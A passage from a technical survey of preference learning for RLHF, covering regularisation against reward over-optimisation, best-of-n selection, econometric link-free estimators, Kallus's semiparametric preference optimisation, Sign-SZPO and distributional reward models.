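$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\alpha}\right],$$

which punishes a policy more for making a few rare responses much more common. When this divergence has a fixed limit and $\alpha = 2$, the optimal policy weights a response in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a threshold, instead of exponentially. In both the stretched-reward experiment and the attack, the second reward model's score then rose and levelled off without collapsing. Both evaluations used reward models as judges, so they do not establish that people would have preferred the result.

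The ordinary KL penalty still helps. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained on a standard reward model did much better with the penalty than without it.

Gui and colleagues provide the broadest measurements with a known true reward. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks whose answers a program can check, with 32 responses to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the four highest-scoring responses were at least as likely to be correct as the average response. All six exceptions came from a Python programming task. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at $n = 2$ and was 5.9 percentage points lower at $n = 32$. Selecting with three other reward models was less accurate than picking a response at random, by 7.6 points for Nemotron-340B, 16.5 for Starling-7B and 17.1 for InternLM2-7B. Problems that appear only beyond 32 samples would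 not show up in these data.

These results also bear on trained policies because, as Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) note in *Best-of-Tails*, choosing among sampled responses with probability proportional to $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ approximates the KL-regularised optimum. For each prompt, they estimate the shape of the scores' upper tail and select more cautiously when it is heavy, by which they mean that many responses score close to the maximum. Their method did better than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tests.

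Gui and colleagues found that the spread of the top scores was a poor predictor of where a limit on $n$ would help. It scored 0.36 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Checking whether the top-scoring responses were correct scored 0.98, and ordinary ranking accuracy scored 0.97. Both of these measures require correct answers or trusted judgements, which a developer would have to collect from people for open-ended conversation. Gui and colleagues could not compare their method with that of Hsu and colleagues under equal conditions.

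## Estimators that do not fix the noise distribution

One way to avoid choosing a wrong link is to assume only that a larger reward gap makes the better response more likely to win. Econometricians have estimated choice models this way since the 1970s, and recent papers adapt their methods to language models.

In the earlier four-response example, annotators preferred A to C 90% of the time, B to D 70% and D to C 72%. The logistic link ranked A above B, although B was better. If the link is unknown, these three percentages don't determine the order of A and B. B's gap over C is the sum of the gaps that produce 70% and 72%, and whether that sum exceeds the gap that produces 90% depends on the link.

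Suppose the dataset also contains three responses to another prompt, E, F and G. Annotators prefer E to F 70% of the time, F to G 72% and E to G 92%. The gaps behind 70% and 72% add up to the gap behind 92%, which is larger than the gap behind 90%, so B is better than A. This argument works without a formula for the link, as long as the same link applies to both prompts.

### Four estimators from econometrics

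Let the reward be linear in the embedding, with coefficients $b$, and let $z$ again be the difference between the two responses' embeddings. The annotator picks the first response when $b \cdot z + e > 0$, where $e$ is the difference in latent noise. The choices do not determine the scale of the reward, so the methods below estimate only the direction of $b$.

Charles Manski's maximum score estimator (1975) chooses the direction that ranks the recorded winner first in as many comparisons as possible. For a reward model, this means maximising accuracy on the training pairs. *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the noise $e$ must have a median of zero for every pair, so that the better response wins more than half the time. Its spread and shape can otherwise differ from pair to pair, so careless annotators and difficult prompts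 do not bias the estimate.

The maximum score estimator converges slowly. If the estimated direction is off by a small angle $\delta$, it misranks a fraction of the comparisons proportional to $\delta$. In these comparisons the better response wins by a margin that is also proportional to $\delta$, so expected accuracy falls by only about $\delta^2$. With $n$ labels, the random error in the measured difference in accuracy between the estimated and true directions is about $\sqrt{\delta/n}$. The loss and the random error are equal when $\delta$ is about $n^{-1/3}$, which is the rate that Kim and Pollard proved in 1990. With a smooth objective, the random error is about $\delta/\sqrt n$, which gives the usual rate of $n^{-1/2}$. Ten times the precision therefore takes 1,000 times as many labels with maximum score, and 100 times as many at the usual rate.

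In 1992 Joel Horowitz replaced the count of correct rankings with a smooth curve that steepens as the data grow. This improves the rate to $n^{-s/(2s+1)}$, where $s$ measures the smoothness of the noise distribution, but the rate never quite reaches $n^{-1/2}$. Liu and colleagues reach $n^{-1/2}$ with a fixed smooth objective, which can be the ordinary logistic likelihood, but their sufficient conditions include the one used by Ruud and by Li and Duan for wrong links, that the average $z$ among pairs with the same gap is linear in the gap. These conditions also require the choice probability to depend on the pair only through the gap, which removes most of the tolerance for uneven noise.

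Aaron Han's maximum rank correlation estimator, from 1987, assumes that $e$ is independent of the pair, so a larger gap always means a higher chance of winning. The estimator compares each comparison that the first response won with each one that it lost, and finds the direction that most often gives the won comparison the larger gap. Sherman (1993) proved in *The Limiting Distribution of the Maximum Rank Correlation Estimator* that it converges at the rate $n^{-1/2}$ and is approximately normal in large samples.

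The remaining two estimators still use the likelihood. Cosslett (1983), in *Distribution-Free Maximum Likelihood Estimator of the Binary Choice Model*, maximises it over the coefficients and all distribution functions at once, and proves that both estimates are consistent. Groeneboom and Hendrickx (2016), in *Current status linear regression*, study a closely related model. They cite a proof that the maximum likelihood estimator of the coefficients converges at $n^{-1/3}$ in that model, and describe whether it achieves $n^{-1/2}$ as an open question. They also construct other estimators from the same fitted distribution by solving an equation for the coefficients instead of maximising the likelihood. These converge at $n^{-1/2}$ and had clearly smaller variance in simulations.

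Klein and Spady (1993), in *An Efficient Semiparametric Estimator for Binary Response Models*, use the labels of comparisons with similar gaps to estimate the link smoothly for each candidate $b$, then insert that estimate into the likelihood. Their estimator attains the lower bound on variance that Cosslett (1987), in *Efficiency Bounds for Distribution-Free Estimators of the Binary Choice*, derived for methods that assume no noise distribution. In simulations, it was only modestly less precise than maximum likelihood under the correct distribution.

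| Estimator | Assumption about the noise | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum score | Median zero for every pair | $n^{-1/3}$ |
| Maximum rank correlation | One distribution for all pairs | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Likelihood over all distributions | One distribution for all pairs | At least $n^{-1/3}$ |
| Klein and Spady | Depends on the pair only through the gap | $n^{-1/2}$, lowest possible variance |

The embeddings determine how much precision is lost by not knowing the link. In the efficient score that Groeneboom and Hendrickx give, $z$ enters only through its difference from the average $z$ among comparisons with the same gap. If that average is linear in the gap, the direction of $b$ can be estimated as precisely in large samples without knowing the link as with it. But under the same condition, fitting a logistic link gets the direction right even when that link is wrong.

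Westerlund (2014) notes in *Indirect Estimation of Semiparametric Binary Choice Models* that analysts have found Klein and Spady's estimator hard to implement, and therefore not very attractive for applied work.

Knowing the distribution of the inputs can substitute for knowing the link. The derivative of $F(b\cdot z)$ with respect to $z$ is $F'(b\cdot z)\,b$, which points along $b$ for every pair, so its average does too. Stoker (1984), in *Consistent Estimation of Scaled Coefficients*, uses integration by parts to show that this average equals

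$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{\partial \log p(z)}{\partial z}\, y\right],$$

where $p$ is the density of $z$ and $y$ is the label. For standard normal $z$ this is just the average of $z\,y$. For embeddings, however, estimating $p$ is as impractical here as it was for reweighting the comparisons.

A neural reward is not linear in fixed features, but Matzkin (1992), in *Nonparametric and Distribution-Free Estimation of the Binary Threshold Crossing*, proved that choices can identify the model even when neither the systematic part of the valuation nor the noise distribution has a parametric form. Finding a method that can train a language model remains a problem.

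### A policy class as a single-index model

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, starts from DPO's formula for the reward in terms of the optimal policy, $r(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a constant for each prompt. For any policy $\pi_\theta$, define

$$h_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}, \qquad t_\theta = h_\theta(x,y) - h_\theta(x,y').$$

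If $\pi_\theta$ is the optimal policy, the true reward gap is $\beta t_\theta$, so

$$P(y\succ y'\mid x) = F(\beta t_\theta) = \Psi(t_\theta).$$

Econometricians call this a single-index model, because the probability depends on the prompt and both responses only through one number, the index $t_\theta$. DPO sets $\Psi$ to the logistic function. Kallus allows $\Psi$ to be any increasing function, so the unknown $\beta$ can be treated as part of $\Psi$.

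The index then has no fixed scale, but the policy doesn't need one because the developer chooses the temperature after training, so that the KL divergence from the reference policy reaches a set budget. This step requires prompts but no further labels.

A harder problem is that an unknown link might leave more than the scale unidentified. For any increasing function $m$, the index $m(t_\theta)$ with a suitably adjusted link gives the same probabilities as $t_\theta$. With only two possible responses to each prompt, the data cannot distinguish $m(t_\theta)$ from $t_\theta$, and the two would lead to different policies.

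A third response constrains $m$, because gaps have to add up. Suppose A is ahead of B by 1 and B is ahead of C by 1, so A is ahead of C by 2. Squaring the gaps would give 1, 1 and 4, and no three scores have those gaps. In general, $m$ has to satisfy

$$m(u+v) = m(u) + m(v)$$

for every $u$ and $v$ that occur as neighbouring gaps. If the responses are varied enough to supply such triples throughout the range, the only increasing solutions are $m(u) = au$ with $a > 0$, so only the scale remains unknown. The comparison of E, F and G in the opening example relied on the same additivity. The three responses need not all appear in the dataset for one prompt, but annotators must have some chance of seeing each of the three pairs.

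### Three ways to train the policy

Kallus's isotonic method follows Cosslett. It alternates between fitting the best increasing link to the current policy's indices and improving the policy with that link held fixed. To fit the link, it sorts the comparisons by index and averages neighbouring labels that break the increasing order. For example, labels of 0, 1, 0 and 1 become 0, ½, ½ and 1. Kallus proves that the policy converges to the optimal one but gives no rate. The fitted link is a step function. On each flat step, a small change to the policy leaves the likelihood unchanged, which makes optimisation difficult.

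The plug-in method follows Klein and Spady. It predicts each label from a weighted average of the labels of other comparisons, using a kernel that gives the most weight to those with the closest indices. Errors in this estimated link affect the policy only through second-order terms, so a moderately accurate link is enough. Reversing the sign of every index leaves the objective unchanged, so training can produce a policy that seeks the worst responses. After training, Kallus checks whether the index is positively correlated with the labels and reverses its sign if not.

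The ranking method adapts Han's estimator. Write $s_i$ for the index of comparison $i$ in favour of the recorded winner. Ordinary DPO minimises the sum of $\log(1+e^{-s_i})$, while the ranking version minimises

$$\sum_{i,j}\log\left(1+e^{-(s_i+s_j)}\right).$$

A batch of 16 comparisons therefore gives 256 terms. This loss is easy to optimise, but its logistic form brings back part of the original problem. If the index could take any value for each comparison, the loss would be smallest at the log-odds of the recorded preferences, as DPO's loss would be. Kallus's theorem for the ranking method covers the original count of correctly ordered comparisons, not this smooth substitute.

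The guarantees also weaken as the policy class becomes more flexible. In one of Kallus's examples, the bound on the policy's error shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/4}$ for the plug-in method and $n^{-1/12}$ for the ranking method. Halving the bound then takes 16 times as many comparisons for the plug-in method and about 4,000 times as many for the ranking method.

### Tests with a link that departs from the logistic

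Kallus tested the methods on simulated preferences with the link

$$F(\Delta) = \tfrac12\sigma\big(4(\Delta-s)\big) + \tfrac12\sigma\big(4(\Delta+s)\big).$$

The noise distribution is logistic at $s = 0$. For larger $s$, it matches annotators who favour whichever response they see first by $s$ units, when the order is random. At $s = 1.5$, a response with a reward advantage of 1 wins only 56% of comparisons, and one with an advantage of 2 wins 94%. Converting these win rates to log-odds makes the larger advantage look 11.5 times as big as the smaller one instead of twice as big.

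Each simulated dataset had 1,000 comparisons among 10 possible responses, and the policy was a small neural network. Kallus repeated the experiment 1,000 times and compared the average true reward at a KL divergence of 0.2. All the methods did well at $s = 0$. DPO worsened steadily as $s$ grew, and so did the ranking method, though small departures from the logistic had little effect on it. The isotonic method produced less reward than the plug-in method, but its reward stayed roughly level as $s$ grew. The plug-in method was best at every $s$, including zero.

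The second experiment trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. A Skywork reward model with 1.7 billion parameters served as the true reward. Kallus sampled two responses to each prompt, rescaled the reward gaps to a standard deviation of 1, and drew the labels from a similar family of links. The methods performed about equally well under the logistic link, and DPO again fell behind as the link became less logistic. This time the ranking method was the steadiest alternative. The isotonic and plug-in methods gave noisy results, even though Kallus had mixed 5% of a logistic curve into their links to stabilise them.

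Kallus cautions that this experiment is small and that its results should be read qualitatively. It had four replications, and each evaluation used 64 prompts from the same pool as the training data. Each run made 25 updates with 16 comparisons each, so the policy learned from about 400 comparisons. Because the same reward model generated the labels and scored the final responses, the test isolates the effect of the link but does not measure whether people would prefer the results.

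### Using only the sign of a vote

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, discard even more of the information in a preference. Their algorithm has no reward model and estimates no link. Each update has four steps:

1. Add a small random vector $\mu v$ to the policy's parameters.
2. Generate $N$ pairs of batches, with $D$ complete runs from the old policy in one batch and $D$ from the altered policy in the other.
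3. Ask an annotator which batch in each pair is better.
4. Move the parameters along $v$ if the altered policy wins the majority of votes, and along $-v$ if it loses.

For small $\mu$, the policy's average reward changes by roughly $\mu$ times the inner product of $v$ and the gradient. A correct vote therefore moves the parameters in a direction that raises the average reward, whatever the link function.

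Zhang and Ying assume that the link is symmetric, smooth and strictly increasing, with a positive slope at zero. The annotator judges batches by their average reward. Under these conditions and a smoothness condition on the policy's value, the expected size of the gradient falls to at most about

$$\sqrt d\left(\sqrt{\frac{H}{T}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{F'(0)}\,N^{1/4}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_D}\right),$$

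where $d$ is the number of parameters, $T$ the number of updates and $H$ the length of a run. The last term reflects the smallest difference in value that comparisons of batches can reliably detect, and $\varepsilon_D$ shrinks roughly as $H/\sqrt D$. A small gradient means that the policy is near a stationary point, which may not be the best policy available.

The batches matter because the majority can favour the worse policy when annotators judge single runs. Suppose the altered policy is 1 point better in 60% of comparisons and 10 points worse in the other 40%. It is 3.4 points worse on average, but a consistent annotator would vote for it 60% of the time. Averaging many runs would reveal the loss, although Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not judge the average of a large batch accurately.

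They tested the algorithm on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with labels drawn from either a logistic or a linear link. All the methods started from the same policy, which imitated expert behaviour, and those that needed a link assumed the logistic one. The table shows the average return of the final policy over 50 runs. ZPG is an earlier algorithm by Zhang and Ying that uses the assumed link to estimate the size of each difference in value.

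| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, then policy | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

Sign-SZPO lost about 50 points on each robot when the link changed, while ZPG lost 388 and 248. The mismatch may not explain all of that difference. The evolution strategy, which repeatedly alters the policy and keeps the preferred version, assumes no link but still lost 415 points on Hopper, so the linear labels may also have been less informative there. In addition, the experiment used one comparison per update, so the recorded preference rate was always 0 or 1 and gave ZPG little information to convert into differences.

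Scaling the method to language models would be difficult. The robot policies had several thousand parameters, and for a model with 600 million, the factor $\sqrt d$ would make the bound about 300 times weaker. The algorithm also needs labels on fresh outputs at every update, so a developer cannot run it on an existing preference dataset.

### Reward models that output a distribution

Another approach gives each response a distribution of scores instead of one score plus noise of a fixed shape. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward From Preferences* does this with a finite set of ratings. The model outputs a probability $p(s \mid x,y)$ for each rating $s$, treats the ratings of two responses as independent, and sets

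$$P(y \succ y'\mid x) = \sum_s p(s\mid x,y)\sum_{s'<s} p(s'\mid x,y').$$

In the continuous version of this model, Bradley–Terry is the special case in which every score follows a Gumbel distribution with the same shape. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2% on four reward-model benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o, the best model it was compared with. The models also differed in size and training data, so the freer noise model may not have caused the gain.

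*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) drops the fixed set of ratings. Its reward model generates scores by gradually turning random noise into a sample, as image generators often do, so the score distribution can have any shape, including one with several peaks. The paper reports that the model matches or exceeds the accuracy of baselines trained on the same data, and that using it as the reward in RLHF produces better policies.

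If each response can have its own rating distribution, of any shape, the model can even represent cyclic preferences. Suppose response A receives ratings of 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B receives 1, 6 or 8, and C receives 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9, although all three have an average rating of 5.

This flexibility makes the distributions hard to identify from comparisons. Suppose one response always receives a score of 5 and another receives 1 or 8 with equal probability. Each wins half the time, and the second has the lower average, 4.5. If the second received 2 or 9 instead, it would have the higher average, 5.5, but each would still win half the time, so no number of comparisons between them could distinguish the two cases.

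The ordinal model's loss counts a tie as a failure to predict the label. If annotators split evenly on a pair, two identical distributions over the nine ratings give each response at most a 44% chance of winning. The loss is lower if one response always receives the middle rating and the other receives the top or bottom rating with equal probability, because the two responses then never tie. A distribution with two peaks is therefore not good evidence that annotators disagree about that response. The paper's optional labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" help to fix the scale but require extra annotation.

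The shape matters once a policy uses more than the average. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues for turning the distribution into a single effective reward, and one of its two routes is to optimise against an unfavourable distribution near the fitted one. If $\eta$ is the price of moving away from the fitted distribution, measured in KL divergence, the standard result is

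$$r_{\text{eff}} = -\eta\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\eta}\right].$$

At $\eta = 2$, a response certain to receive a 5 still scores 5, while one that receives 1 or 9 with equal probability drops to 2.35. This penalty makes sense if the spread reflects ignorance about the reward, but if it reflects divided tastes, the policy learns to avoid responses that some people love. The models that *RewardUQ* compares separate the two more clearly. They keep the logistic link for noise in choices and use upper and lower bounds on the reward to represent uncertainty from limited data.

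### Assumptions that remain

Randomly flipping preference labels at a rate below ½ changes only the shape of the link function. Unlike flip-corrected losses, Kallus's isotonic and plug-in methods therefore need no estimate of the flip rate.

Fitting a single increasing link to all annotators can still misrank responses when some annotators are noisier than others. In the earlier example, careful annotators preferred A to C more often than careless ones preferred B to C, although B was better than A. Any increasing link shared by both groups therefore gives A the larger gap over C, which ranks A above B. Maximum score avoids this mistake because it uses only the fact that both responses beat C, but for the same reason it cannot order A and B from these comparisons. Kallus doubts that knowing only which response in each pair is better can identify the optimal policy when the policy class is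 much more complex than a linear index, since many different rewards agree on those signs.

Like Bradley–Terry, Kallus's methods and Sign-SZPO assume one reward for everyone, so they cannot represent a cycle of majority preferences. A model with free score distributions might fit such a cycle, but recovering what each group wants requires annotator-specific models.

Kallus's guarantees also require that the network can represent the optimal policy. If it cannot, the three learners may converge to different policies, and no theorem bounds how far these are from the best one.

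The benefit of estimating the link function instead of fixing it also depends on the dataset. When most preferences are weak, the logistic fit is already close to correct, and estimating the link function mainly adds variance. When many are strong, the developer needs enough comparisons at each gap size to estimate it.
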